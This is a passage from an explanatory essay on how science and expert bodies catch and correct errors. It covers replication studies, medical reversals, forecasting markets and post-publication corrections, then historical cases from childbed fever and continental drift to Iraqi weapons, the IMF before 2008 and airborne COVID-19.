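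Even excellent peer reviewers would struggle to keep false findings out of journals. Suppose psychologists test 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are correct, with studies that detect a real effect half the time. They will get 50 true positive results, plus 45 false ones, because luck produces a significant result in 5% of the 900 tests of wrong ideas. If journals publish only the positive results, nearly half of the published findings will be false, even though nobody cheated or made a mistake. A reviewer reads one of the 95 papers and cannot see the 905 negative results. Journals do publish mostly positive results. In a sample of SCORE papers, about 90% of the reported tests were significant.

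#### What a failed replication proves

A single failed replication does not prove that the original finding was false. The replication may have missed a real effect by chance, though SCORE's samples were large enough that this should rarely have happened if the original effect sizes were right. It may also have differed from the original study in a way that mattered. Tyner and colleagues cite a 2009 study that asked American voters about President Obama. Somebody repeating it today could ask about Obama again, about the current president or, in another country, about that country's leader, and each choice would test a slightly different claim.

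The replication rate also depends on what counts as success. Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen definitions to their data and got rates from 29% to 75%. The highest came from pooling the old and new data, which favours the original finding because its positive result is in the pool. Under the usual definition, replications of about 10% of the papers produced a significant result that contradicted the original pattern.

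A successful replication has limits too. If the original questionnaire was misleading, asking a thousand more people the same questions will confirm the mistake.

Replication failures are therefore weak evidence about any one paper but strong evidence about the literature as a whole. A reader who knows nothing else about a significant result picked at random from these journals should give it about an even chance of replicating.

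#### Reanalysing the same data

SCORE also had other researchers reanalyse the original data. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), at least five analysts worked separately on each of 100 papers and chose their own methods. About three quarters of their analyses reached the original conclusion, 24% found no clear effect and 2% found the opposite. But only 34% produced an effect size close to the published one. Since competent analysts can get different estimates from the same data, there is good reason to have several teams analyse it.

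### When trials overturn medical practice

Doctors often use a treatment for years before anyone compares it with an alternative in a randomised trial. Prasad and colleagues (2013), in *A decade of reversal*, read ten years of original articles in one leading medical journal and found 363 that tested an established practice. In 146 of them (40%), the practice turned out to be no better than a simpler or older one, a result they called a medical reversal. Another 138 confirmed the practice, and the rest were inconclusive.

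Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, found 396 reversals in *JAMA*, *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*. One concerned the long compression stockings that national guidelines recommended to prevent blood clots after a stroke. In a trial of about 2,500 patients, 10% of those who wore the stockings developed clots, as did 10.5% of those who did not. Skin damage and other harms affected 5% of the wearers and 1% of the other patients.

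The share of trials that count as reversals varies a great deal with the field and with what one divides by.

| Review | Reversals | Share of all the studies of medical practices | Share of those that tested an established practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues, one journal, 2001–2010 | 146 | 11% | 40% |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues, three journals, up to 2017 | 396 | 13% | 24% |
| Cancer journals, 2009–2018 | 64 | 4% | 13% |

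The cancer figures come from *The frequency of medical reversals*, which applied the same approach to leading oncology journals.

None of these percentages is an error rate for medicine as a whole. Researchers rarely spend millions of dollars testing a practice that nobody doubts, such as setting broken bones, so the practices they test are more questionable than most. Editors of prestigious journals also prefer surprising results. But many doubtful practices have never been tested in a trial, and nobody knows how many would fail.

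Some of the reversals may themselves be wrong. Herrera-Perez and colleagues count a 2006 British trial of yearly mammograms for women in their forties as a reversal because it found no statistically significant difference in breast cancer deaths. But women offered screening had 17% fewer such deaths, and the data were compatible with anything from a 34% reduction to a 4% increase, so the result was unclear and did not show that screening fails. A later analysis of the same trial found significantly fewer deaths in the first ten years, and in 2024 the US Preventive Services Task Force advised women to start regular screening at 40.

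Medical researchers overturned these practices. They corrected other specialists because they had run randomised comparisons, while guideline committees had often relied on experience, weaker studies or a plausible theory. Companies have little reason to find out whether a treatment they already sell works. Funders without a commercial interest paid the full cost of 64% of the reversal trials and companies alone paid for 9%, although industry funded between 35% and 49% of trials on the main American register in recent years.

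Doctors are slow to give up a practice after a trial has discredited it, according to Herrera-Perez and colleagues. The medical literature can therefore correct an error years before patients benefit.

### Predicting which findings will hold up

The economist Robin Hanson proposed in the 1990s that scientists should bet on scientific claims. Replication projects made this practical, because each bet can be settled as soon as the new data arrive. Anna Dreber and colleagues ran the first markets on a large replication project, in psychology, and Colin Camerer and colleagues did the same for economics and for the *Nature* and *Science* experiments. The traders, mostly academics, answered a survey and then used tokens exchangeable for money to buy contracts that paid out if a finding replicated.

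Gordon and colleagues pooled the forecasts of 103 replications. If a price above 50% counts as a prediction of success, the markets were right 73% of the time and the average survey answer 66%. Always predicting failure would have been right about half the time. Both methods were too optimistic. The average market price was 63%, but only 49% of the findings replicated. The markets' lead came from the psychology projects, while in economics and in the *Nature* and *Science* experiments, markets and surveys were right equally often.

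A stricter test uses market prices to choose which studies to repeat. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues had 162 social scientists trade on whether 41 experiments would replicate, then repeated the twelve with the highest final prices and the twelve with the lowest. Ten of the top twelve replicated, compared with four of the bottom twelve.

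So the research community had a fair idea of which findings were weak, and the journals had published them anyway. This shows that asking many peers can reveal information that two or three reviewers' reports do not. It does not show that the traders were better judges than the journals' reviewers, because the traders knew that many replications fail and only had to predict a result, whereas a reviewer also has to consider whether the paper is original and important.

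Forecasts of whether findings will hold up are not always accurate. In 22 tests of whether established theories held in a new setting, forecasts from prediction markets and surveys were right only 50% of the time. Cancer researchers who predicted whether five mouse studies would replicate were right in only 30% of cases, and none of the studies replicated.

#### Laypeople and students

*Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully* (Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers, 2020) asked 233 people without a doctorate in psychology to predict whether 27 well-known findings would replicate. Those who read only a short description were right 59% of the time, and those who also learned how strong the original evidence was were right 67% of the time. The findings came from two of the projects in Gordon's pooled data, and the academics' markets had been right in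 36 of 45 cases on those two projects. That suggests academics know more, though these figures compare individual laypeople with a market, which should be more accurate than most of its own traders.

In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, Marcoci and colleagues (2025) compared undergraduates with more experienced researchers, most of them graduate students. Both groups judged whether claims from early studies of the pandemic would replicate, discussed them and then revised their estimates. On the 29 claims with a usable replication, the undergraduates were right 69% of the time and the experienced group 61%, but Marcoci and colleagues did not find a reliable difference in skill.

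Neither group did well, although the comparison seems to favour the amateurs. Nineteen of the 29 claims replicated, so someone who always said "yes" would have been right 66% of the time. The claims ranged from Italian jokes about lockdown to the severity of COVID-19 among older Mexicans, and nobody was an expert on all of them. The study shows that general training in research methods added little on these questions, but not whether an epidemiologist would do better on epidemiology.

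Within SCORE, human forecasters did about as well as in the earlier projects. Mody and colleagues report in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* that markets correctly predicted the outcomes of 73% of 37 replications, and discussion groups 68%. Three automated systems did much worse. Rajtmajer and colleagues found in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* that the systems could roughly imitate human judgements but could not tell which findings would replicate. The systems were built for a programme that began in 2019, so the result is a poor guide to what current language models can do.

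#### Academics against students and online workers

DellaVigna and Pope (2017), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, compared how well a crowd of experts and crowds of amateurs predicted the results of an experiment. They paid nearly 10,000 online workers to press two keys alternately for ten minutes, and varied the incentive, for example by offering money or by telling people how others had done. Before anyone had seen the full results, they asked 208 academics to predict how many points workers would score under fifteen of the incentives. PhD students, undergraduates, business students and 762 online workers made the same predictions.

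The academics' average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the results and was more accurate than those of 96% of the individual academics. Even an average of five forecasts was much more accurate than a single one. Full professors, frequently cited researchers and those who had worked on the topic forecast no better than others, although the academics had expected citations to matter.

Whether the academics beat the amateurs depends on how one scores them. Suppose three incentives produce scores of 1,500, 1,900 and 2,100, and a forecaster guesses 1,000, 1,400 and 1,600. Every guess is 500 too low, but the order is right. The online workers often made this kind of mistake, so their guesses were further off than the academics'. Individually, they ranked the incentives just as well as the academics did, and their average ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with the true one, against 0.83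 for the academics. The workers' forecasts would therefore have been enough for a manager who only wanted to know which incentive works best.

DellaVigna and Pope also used some of each person's forecasts to predict who would do well on the rest. The top fifth of the undergraduates and PhD students were about 15% more accurate than the academics. The Good Judgment Project similarly found that a track record was a better guide to accuracy in geopolitical forecasting than a professional title.

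Pressing keys is an artificial task, and the forecasters spent only minutes on it, so specialists may have a bigger advantage where institutions and details matter. But averaging also improves forecasts about real policies. *Policy choice and the wisdom of crowds* uses predictions by 863 academics about experiments in Jordan, Kenya, Sweden and the United States, on topics such as vaccination and job training. Individual academics picked the more effective of two policies 65% of the time, while the average forecast of thirty academics did so 86% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority of 31 people who were each right 65% of the time would have been right about 96% of the time, so the academics probably shared some mistakes.

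### Correcting the record after publication

#### The Reinhart-Rogoff spreadsheet

In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that advanced economies with public debt above 90% of annual output had shrunk by 0.1% a year on average since the Second World War. Politicians in Europe and the United States cited the 90% threshold as a reason to cut spending. Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tried to reproduce the figure for a class and could not. Reinhart and Rogoff sent him their spreadsheet, and he saw that a formula for the average left out five of the twenty countries.

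In April 2013 Herndon and his teachers Michael Ash and Robert Pollin published a corrected average of 2.2% growth. The spreadsheet error accounted for only about 0.3 percentage points of the difference from Reinhart and Rogoff's figure. The rest came from missing years for some countries and from the method of averaging. Reinhart and Rogoff had averaged each country's years first and then averaged the countries, so one year in which New Zealand's economy shrank by 7.6% counted as much as nineteen years in which Britain's grew by an average of 2.4% a year. For those two countries, their method gives −2.6%, while averaging all twenty years gives 1.9%.

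Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the formula error within days but defended their averaging. They had a case, because nineteen years in one country are not nineteen independent pieces of evidence. Growth was also still slower when debt was above 90% of GDP in the corrected figures, though there was no sudden drop. Anyone could check the formula, but how to weight countries was a matter of judgement, and the two sides never agreed on it.

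The correction took three years. It came from a student who was well trained but had no reputation, and he needed the authors' own file to find the mistake. Most would-be critics do not get the data. SCORE's researchers could obtain it for only 24% of 600 papers they checked. With both the data and the code, they could reproduce 91% of the results at least approximately. When they had to rebuild the data from public sources, they could reproduce only 38%, and it is hard to say how many of those failures were the authors' errors.

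#### Retractions and corrections

A journal can retract a paper it no longer stands behind. In 2013 Grant Steen, Arturo Casadevall and Ferric Fang examined 2,047 retracted biomedical papers and found that retraction took 33 months on average. The average was 50 months for papers published in 2002 or earlier and 24 months for later ones. Journals had probably become quicker, but the gap exaggerates the improvement because slow retractions of the newer papers had not happened yet. An earlier analysis of the same papers attributed about two thirds of the retractions to misconduct and only about a fifth to honest error. When journals act on honest errors, they usually publish a correction.

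Corrections are common where people look for them. *Errata for trial publications are not uncommon, are frequently not trivial* found published corrections for 24 of 127 articles on clinical trials. Six of the 38 errors were serious enough to affect the main conclusions. In one, the article had wrongly called the benefit of a drug dose significant.

Scientists continue to rely on papers after journals retract them. Tzu-Kun Hsiao and Jodi Schneider (2021) examined about 13,000 passages in biomedical articles that cited a paper after its retraction, and only 5.4% mentioned the retraction. Many authors had presumably copied the reference from an older article or saved the paper before the journal withdrew it.

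#### PubPeer

Since 2012, anyone has been able to comment on published papers on the website PubPeer, anonymously if they wish. Much of the criticism there concerns images, such as the same photograph presented as the result of two different experiments. The microbiologist Elisabeth Bik, a prolific contributor to the site, and two colleagues examined more than 20,000 peer-reviewed biomedical papers by eye and found suspicious duplicate images in about 4% of them.

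PubPeer is a fairly pure case of open competition, since commenters need no credentials and their comments carry no authority. They are good at finding errors but have no power to fix them. José-Luis Ortega and Lorena Delgado-Quirós (2023) studied about 17,000 papers with PubPeer comments and found that journals had issued a notice for only 21.5% of those that seemed to need one.

Comments on PubPeer in 2015 questioned images in papers by the neuroscientist Marc Tessier-Lavigne, who became president of Stanford University the following year. Little happened until late 2022, when Theo Baker, a student journalist, reported on them. An outside panel then found manipulated data in several papers, but no evidence that Tessier-Lavigne had manipulated any himself or had known about it at the time. He resigned in 2023, and journals retracted three of the papers, all more than twenty years old. Amateur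 and anonymous critics had spotted the problem, but the institutions acted only after publicity, and it took specialists to establish what had happened.

#### Automated checks

Software can find some kinds of error much faster than people can. Statcheck, for example, recalculates statistical results from the figures printed beside them. In 2016 Michèle Nuijten and colleagues reported using it to check decades of psychology papers. They found that half of the papers that used the kind of statistical tests it checks had at least one inconsistent result, and one in eight had an inconsistency that might have changed the conclusion.

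Language models can look for a wider range of mistakes. In 2024 a widely reported study warned about toxic flame retardants in black plastic kitchen utensils. Its authors had multiplied 60 by 7,000 and got 42,000 instead of 420,000, which made exposure look close to the safety limit when it was less than a tenth of the limit. Volunteers then started a project to check papers with AI models, which can catch such an error in seconds.

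In late 2025 Federico Bianchi, James Zou and colleagues used a language model to look for objective errors, such as faulty formulas and miscalculations, in papers that had passed peer review at leading machine-learning conferences. Human experts examined 316 of the errors it reported and confirmed 263. The model found an average of 3.8 errors per paper at NeurIPS in 2021 and 5.9 in 2025, though most were minor.

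About one in six of the reported errors was a false alarm, so someone competent still has to check each one before accusing an author of a mistake. Editors already leave most of the serious complaints on PubPeer without a published response, and they would have far more to handle if every journal received a list of possible errors for every paper.

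## Historical errors of expert bodies

Replications and planted errors show how well researchers catch routine mistakes. Critics of experts more often point to cases where a whole profession or government agency was badly wrong for years while someone with less authority was right.

### What famous errors can show

A list of famous errors cannot show how often experts are wrong. Suppose experts reach 10,000 firm conclusions and ten of their mistakes become well known. The list of ten would look the same whether the experts had made 50 mistakes or 5,000.

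Lists of famous expert errors also give a distorted picture of how errors are corrected. Errors that specialists fix within a year attract little attention, so the famous ones mostly took longer to correct. Errors that nobody has found are missing from the lists, which makes correction look more certain than it is.

To estimate how often experts are wrong, researchers have to start from a full set of expert conclusions and count the failures, as the reviews of medical reversals tried to do with trials in leading journals. Accurate case histories can instead show what evidence people had at the time, who disagreed and what changed the experts' minds, but the popular versions of some of the best-known cases are inaccurate.

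### Childbed fever

In the 1840s, most doctors believed that childbed fever, which killed many women soon after they gave birth, had many causes, including bad air. Vienna's general hospital had two maternity clinics. The First trained doctors, who also dissected corpses, and the Second trained midwives, who did not. About a fifth as many women died in the Second. In May 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis, a junior doctor in the First Clinic, began making everyone wash their hands in a chlorine solution before examining patients. Over the next 22 months 2.2% of the women there died, compared with 13.7% in 1846.

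The doctors who doubted Semmelweis had a reasonable objection, although in the popular version his superiors rejected overwhelming evidence out of pride. The New York Review of Books wrote that he revealed how "professional eminence and authority could breed crass stupidity and bitter jealousy". Kadar and Croft (2020), in *Why Semmelweis's doctrine was rejected*, translated an 1850 editorial from a Paris medical journal that accepted his figures but argued that something else could have caused the fall in deaths, because epidemics of childbed fever came and went unpredictably. The death rate had been below 4% in each of the first three months of 1847, before the hand washing began, and there were new outbreaks that autumn, after it began. An early announcement of the discovery weakened the case by comparing the two bad months just before the change with the six months after it, which gave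 a fall from 18% to 2.45%.

Semmelweis had better evidence than a before-and-after comparison. The hospital had once swapped the two clinics' wards, and the high death rate moved with the First Clinic to its new rooms, which is hard to explain by bad air. However, he did not publish a full account until 1860.

Doctors at Vienna's First Clinic probably kept washing their hands with chlorine after Semmelweis lost his post in 1849, even though his successor, Carl Braun, was one of his fiercest critics. Jadraque and Carter (2017) reach this conclusion in *What happened at Vienna's Allgemeines Krankenhaus*. They calculated that by the end of 1853 the clinic had had 66 more deaths than it would have had at Semmelweis's death rate. At the 1846 rate it would have had about 2,200 more.

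Braun rejected Semmelweis's theory that childbed fever had only one cause, decaying organic matter. Semmelweis came to define the disease by that cause, so a case with any other cause did not count as childbed fever. Braun listed thirty possible causes, with infection from corpses as number 28. Politics also played a part, since younger professors were using Semmelweis's success against his chief, Johann Klein.

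Historians and philosophers still disagree about how much blame the doctors deserve. Uppsala University's *Why did doctors refuse to wash their hands?* (2025) describes a study that attributes the rejection to a clash with accepted thinking rather than to weak evidence. The philosopher Dana Tulodziecki argued in *Shattering the Myth of Semmelweis* that Semmelweis was not the excellent reasoner others had thought, though Kadar and Croft say she misread the order in which he developed his theory. Both sides could be partly right, because the deaths in the two clinics were a good reason to try chlorine but a much weaker reason to believe that the disease had a single cause.

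Semmelweis was not the only dissenter. The Boston doctor Oliver Wendell Holmes, father of the judge who wrote the *Abrams* dissent, had argued in 1843 that doctors carried childbed fever from patient to patient. Bacteriologists settled the question around 1880, more than thirty years after Semmelweis introduced chlorine washing and fifteen years after he died. They also showed that he was partly wrong, because the bacteria can come from healthy people as well as decaying matter.

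### Continental drift

In the early twentieth century, most geologists thought the continents had always been where they are now. Many explained mountains as wrinkles on a planet that had shrunk as it cooled. In 1912, the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and had drifted apart. He pointed out that the coasts of Africa and South America fit together and the same rocks and fossils are found on both sides of the Atlantic. Explorers had also found coal and fossils of warm-climate plants in Antarctica.

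Wegener's critics had two good arguments. Wegener suggested that the Earth's rotation and the tides pushed the continents, but the British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys showed that these forces were far too weak. Wegener also relied on measurements that had Greenland moving west by up to 30 metres a year, when the true figure is about 2 centimetres. Inside Science's *Scientific Consensus Is Almost Never Wrong — Almost* (2015) quotes the geologist Benjamin Jordan, who thinks it was unfair to demand a mechanism. That seems right, since people can have good evidence that something happened without knowing how. But a theory that lacks a plausible mechanism needs stronger evidence.

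Continental drift always had some qualified supporters. The South African geologist Alexander du Toit collected more evidence for it, and the British geologist Arthur Holmes suggested around 1930 that slow currents in the hot rock beneath the continents could move them, which is close to the modern explanation. Opposition was strongest in the United States. In an Inside Science article, a writer recalls taking a geology course there in the late 1950s and never hearing Wegener's name.

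Geologists changed their minds because of new data from the sea floor. Harry Hess of Princeton University had captained a ship in the Pacific during the Second World War and used its sonar to record the depth of the ocean. In 1962 he published the idea that new sea floor forms at underwater ridges and spreads outwards. Surveys then found matching magnetic stripes on either side of the ridges. New rock records the direction of the Earth's magnetic field, which reverses from time to time, so a spreading sea floor should produce matching stripes. By the end of the 1960s most geologists accepted that continents move, more than fifty years after Wegener proposed it and over thirty after his death.

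### Stomach ulcers

Until the 1980s, specialists in digestive diseases blamed ulcers on stomach acid, often together with stress. They had good reason to. Drugs that reduce acid healed more than 90% of ulcers, compared with about 30% for a placebo, according to Science-Based Medicine, a medical blog. But the ulcers usually came back when patients stopped the drugs, so something else might have been causing them.

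Researchers had reported bacteria in the stomach since the nineteenth century. According to the usual story, a 1954 study by Eddy Palmer ended this research. Palmer examined samples from 1,180 people and found no bacteria, because he had used a stain that does not show them. Kevin Zollman used this story as a real-life example of his model, in which a misleading result spreads too quickly and everyone gives up on the better theory.

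Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, checked whether researchers were still pursuing a bacterial cause of ulcers when Palmer published his study. They searched 162 English-language articles on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, only one of them in any detail, while 145 mentioned acid. Earlier researchers had blamed the wrong bacteria, and others could not reproduce their results. They conclude that doctors had dropped the theory before Palmer published, so the case does not show that rapid communication misled them. They also doubt that historians will find a better example of rapid communication misleading a field, because a disputed result usually divides researchers instead of persuading them all.

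In 1979 the Australian pathologist Robin Warren noticed spiral bacteria, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, in stomach samples. In 1982 he and Barry Marshall, a trainee doctor, studied 100 patients and found the bacteria in all 13 who had ulcers of the duodenum, just below the stomach. Their first thirty-four attempts to grow the bacteria failed because the laboratory threw the samples away after two days. The thirty-fifth succeeded because the staff left the sample alone over a five-day Easter holiday.

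When Marshall drank the bacteria, he developed an inflamed stomach and took an antibiotic before an ulcer could form, according to Thagard's *Ulcers and Bacteria II* (1997). The experiment therefore showed nothing directly about ulcers, although in the popular story, repeated in the title of Weintraub's *The Doctor Who Drank Infectious Broth, Gave Himself an Ulcer* (2010), it proved his point. Thagard calls the evidence in the mid-1980s "meager". Even specialists interested in the idea disliked how hard its supporters pushed it before anyone had done careful trials. One sceptic, Walter Peterson, told Good Morning America that Marshall "came across as a zealot".

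Between 1985 and 1987, Marshall and his colleagues treated 100 patients with different combinations of drugs. Ulcers healed in 92% of the patients whose bacteria had gone and in 61% of those who still had them. Other groups found similar results, and in 1994 an expert panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for infected patients with ulcers. This was about eleven years after Warren and Marshall's first publication, a fairly quick reversal for such a well-established theory. In 1996, many ordinary doctors were still prescribing only acid-reducing drugs, and some patients had to tell their doctors about the new treatment.

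The Greek doctor John Lykoudis has a stronger case than Marshall for saying he was treated unfairly. From 1958 he gave ulcer patients a mixture of antibiotics, and claimed to have treated 30,000 people with almost perfect results. In 1967 he asked the government to compare his pill with standard treatment in a trial of 100 patients, and it refused. A medical disciplinary committee fined him the following year, and he died in 1980 without knowing that he had been broadly right. But he never identified the bacteria and kept no record of each patient's outcome, so to an official in 1967 he would have looked much like someone selling a useless cure. A small, inexpensive trial would have shown whether his treatment worked, which makes the refusal to run one harder to defend than the initial doubt.

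### Iraqi weapons

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They wrote it in about three weeks, while Congress was deciding whether to authorise a war.

The evidence that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction was thin. United Nations inspectors had been out of the country since 1998. The claim about mobile biological laboratories came largely from an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, whom American intelligence officers had not been able to question properly. The main evidence for a nuclear programme was Iraq's purchase of aluminium tubes, which the CIA thought were for centrifuges that enrich uranium. Analysts also remembered that after the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors had found a nuclear programme more advanced than the agencies had suspected, and they were determined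 not to miss one again.

Some agencies dissented in the estimate itself. Experts at the Department of Energy, who knew the most about centrifuges, thought that the tubes were probably for ordinary rockets. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed and found no compelling case that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. A majority of agencies outvoted them, so, as in the jury calculations, many less-informed votes outweighed a few informed ones. But the dissent covered only part of the estimate, and the State Department's analysts, like the majority, believed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

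UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. By March 2003 they had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme and had shown that documents about an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were fakes. The United States and its allies invaded that month anyway. An American-led team of more than a thousand people then searched the country and reported in 2004 that Iraq had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and had not restarted its nuclear programme. In 2005 a presidential commission concluded that the US intelligence community had been "dead wrong in almost all of its pre-war judgments" about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. The correction took about two years, which is quick compared with corrections in science, but it came too late to affect the decision to invade.

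### The IMF before the 2008 crisis

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) monitors the world economy and warns governments of danger. *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011), by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, reviewed what the Fund told governments between 2004 and 2007. The Fund had been confident that large banks could survive any likely shock, and it had largely endorsed the financial practices that led to the crisis in the United States and Britain. It warned mainly of the wrong danger, a collapse of the dollar caused by trade imbalances.

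Evidence of trouble was public. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office notes that the FBI warned of an "epidemic" of mortgage fraud in 2004, and that by mid-2006 US newspapers and magazines were reporting that the housing bubble had burst. In 2005 Raghuram Rajan, then the IMF's chief economist, told a conference of central bankers that new financial products might have made a disaster more likely. One of the IMF's regular reports also mentioned some of the risks, but in general terms and alongside an optimistic overall forecast. Members of the IMF's board had asked it to include rich countries in its regular checks for economies at risk of a crisis, but it had not done so.

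The evaluators blamed groupthink, "intellectual capture" and a culture that discouraged contrarian views. VoxEU, which publishes commentary by economists, adds that the Fund's views on the United States followed those of the Federal Reserve. So the Fund did not provide an independent check on the American authorities' opinion.

The Evaluation Office wrote with hindsight, which makes the right warnings easy to find. Some economists predict a crash every year, so they will eventually be right. The office partly allowed for this by asking whether the Fund had identified the growing risks, not whether it had predicted the date or size of the crisis, but the Fund failed even by that easier standard.

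The IMF failed to give a timely warning of the financial crisis, and falling house prices and failing banks exposed its error between 2007 and 2008. Its managing director later called this failure a "humbling fact", according to Institutional Investor. The staff reply to an evaluation of the Fund (IMF, 2011) lists the changes made since, including regular early-warning exercises and compulsory checks on the main financial centres.

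### How COVID-19 spreads

On 28 March 2020 the World Health Organization told the public on social media that COVID-19 was not airborne. It thought the virus spread mainly through contaminated surfaces and through droplets that fall to the ground within about a metre of an infected person. It therefore advised people to keep their distance and wash their hands, and said little about ventilation.

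The WHO had some grounds for saying that COVID-19 was not airborne. Most people caught the virus from someone close to them, and early on each infected person passed it to two or three others, compared with 12 to 18 for measles, a disease everyone agrees is airborne. But tiny floating particles, like cigarette smoke, are most concentrated near the person who breathes them out, so airborne spread would also produce close-range infection.

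The WHO also relied on a mistaken rule that droplets larger than 5 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) fall quickly. A 5-micrometre droplet takes about half an hour to fall 1.5 metres in still air, while one of 100 micrometres takes about six seconds. In 2021 the historian Katherine Randall and several aerosol scientists traced the mistake to tuberculosis research, which had found that particles smaller than about 5 micrometres can reach deep into the lungs. Somebody had apparently confused that threshold with the size above which droplets fall quickly.

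Specialists in airborne particles, mostly engineers and physicists, objected almost at once. A group led by the Australian physicist Lidia Morawska raised the matter with the WHO in early April 2020. In July, 239 scientists supported an open letter by Morawska and Donald Milton, an American expert on airborne infection. By then outbreaks had provided striking evidence. At a choir rehearsal in Washington State in March, one person with symptoms had apparently infected 52 of the other 60 singers. But the singers had also sat close together and shared snacks, so this outbreak alone could not settle the argument.

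The WHO conceded in July 2020 that it could not rule out airborne spread of COVID-19 in crowded indoor spaces. Its public advice did not feature airborne particles prominently until the spring of 2021, or use the word "airborne" until that December. Expert advisers to Japan's government were faster, telling people from March 2020 to avoid closed spaces as well as crowds and close contact.

### Who corrected the errors

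| Case | Who was wrong | Who objected | What settled it | Time from challenge to correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Childbed fever | Most leading obstetricians | A junior hospital doctor and a few others | Bacteriology | About 30 years |
| Continental drift | Most geologists, especially in the US | A meteorologist and a minority of geologists | Surveys of the sea floor | Over 50 years |
| Stomach ulcers | Specialists in digestive diseases | A pathologist, a trainee doctor and microbiologists | New ways to sample and grow bacteria, then trials | About 11 years |
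| Iraqi weapons | Most US intelligence agencies | Specialists in two government departments | Searches after the invasion | About 2 years |
| Financial crisis | IMF staff and management | The IMF's own chief economist and outsiders | The crisis itself | About 3 years |
| Airborne COVID-19 | The WHO | Engineers and physicists | Outbreak studies and experiments | 1 to 2 years |

The general public did not correct any of these errors. It came closest on American house prices, when newspapers expressed more concern than the IMF did, but it was much easier to see that houses were overpriced than that banks would fail. Before the Iraq war, most Americans told pollsters that Iraq possessed banned weapons, which is unsurprising because their government had told them so.

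People with training that the leading specialists lacked mattered in three cases. Wegener was a meteorologist, Warren was a pathologist, and Morawska's group knew how particles move through air. Thagard thinks the bacterial theory of ulcers advanced partly because Warren and Marshall bypassed the specialists. In 1983 an Australian meeting of digestive specialists rejected Marshall's paper, but microbiologists at an international meeting in Brussels were interested, and several started looking for the bacteria themselves. Warren and Marshall could bypass the specialists because no single body decided which research was worth doing.

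Qualified people inside the institutions were right about Iraq and the financial crisis, but their colleagues outvoted or ignored them. New information, such as sea-floor maps or the results of a search, finally settled all six cases. Until then, debate kept the right answer available and gave people a reason to look for evidence. This is a weaker role than Mill gave to discussion and a stronger one than Lippmann did. It also helps explain why some corrections took so long, since argument in 1925 could not have produced a map of the Atlantic floor.

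The public may have played a larger part in other cases. In the spring of 2020, for instance, patients identified and named "long COVID" before most doctors recognised it.

### Was there ever a consensus?

In *Why Trust Science?* (2019), the Harvard historian of science Naomi Oreskes defends experts by examining five cases that people cite as failures of science. She found that in most of them the experts had never really agreed.

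- **Limited energy.** In 1873 Edward Clarke, a Harvard professor of medicine, claimed that higher education would shrink women's reproductive organs, because the body has only so much energy to spend. He based this on seven patients. The doctor Mary Putnam Jacobi exposed the flaws in his argument at the time.
- **Continental drift.** American geologists rejected it, but some geologists elsewhere did not.
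- **Eugenics.** Some scientists presented the selective breeding of people as a consequence of evolution. The anthropologist Franz Boas and the geneticists J. B. S. Haldane and Hermann Muller were among its critics.
- **The contraceptive pill.** Many women told their doctors that the pill made them depressed. Most doctors discounted these reports because they did not come from controlled trials.
- **Dental floss.** Reporters announced in 2016 that there was no good evidence for flossing. Oreskes replies that there was evidence, though not from double-blind trials, which are impossible because people know whether they are flossing. In one study, children whose teeth hygienists flossed had much less decay.

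In the 2019 Union of Concerned Scientists interview *Why Trust Science? with Author Naomi Oreskes*, Oreskes said non-specialists should ask whether the experts are a diverse group, have studied the question in several ways and have had enough time, and whether those in the field now agree.

Two of Oreskes's cases are weaker than they look. On floss, journalists got the evidence wrong while dentists were roughly right. On the pill, she says that it causes depression beyond reasonable doubt and that researchers cannot run a double-blind trial of it. But such trials are possible if the women also use another form of contraception. In 2017 Swedish researchers gave 340 women either a common pill or a placebo for three months. Those on the pill reported slightly lower general well-being but no increase in symptoms of depression. Some women may still react badly, but the question is less settled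 than she suggests.

The larger worry is that her rule may exclude expert failures by definition. When experts turn out to be wrong, someone can nearly always find a dissenter and say that there was no real consensus, whereas dissenters are dismissed as cranks when the experts turn out to be right. *Reconceptualizing peptic ulcers as a psychosomatic disorder*, published in 2026, still denies that *Helicobacter pylori* causes ulcers, but hardly anyone would say that doctors therefore have no consensus. Oreskes answers that only disagreement inside the relevant scientific community counts. But then somebody has to decide who belongs to that community, and on COVID-19 the people who were right came mostly from outside infectious disease medicine.

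The rule is useful only if people can apply it before they know who was right. By that test it does fairly well on the six cases. People following it would have avoided certainty about continental drift in the 1930s and about airborne COVID-19 by July 2020. Anyone who read the full Iraq estimate would have seen that the centrifuge experts disagreed with the majority. The rule would have failed on ulcers. Judging by Radomski and colleagues' search, a careful reader in 1953 would have found almost nobody who blamed bacteria, and Lykoudis's later objections reached no international journal.

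Ossar (2022), in *Book Review*, points out that even if there were warning signs at the time, people outside the field might not have been able to find them, since most rely on journalists to learn what experts think. For example, the public version of the 2002 US intelligence estimate on Iraq said that some specialists disagreed about the purpose of Iraq's aluminum tubes, but not that they included the government's own centrifuge experts.

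### Checking the mavericks

A popular internet list names scientists who were supposedly ridiculed by their colleagues and later proved right. In Slate Star Codex's *Learning To Love Scientific Consensus* (2017), Scott Alexander checked the first ten entries. The list is roughly alphabetical, so he could not have picked those ten to suit his argument.

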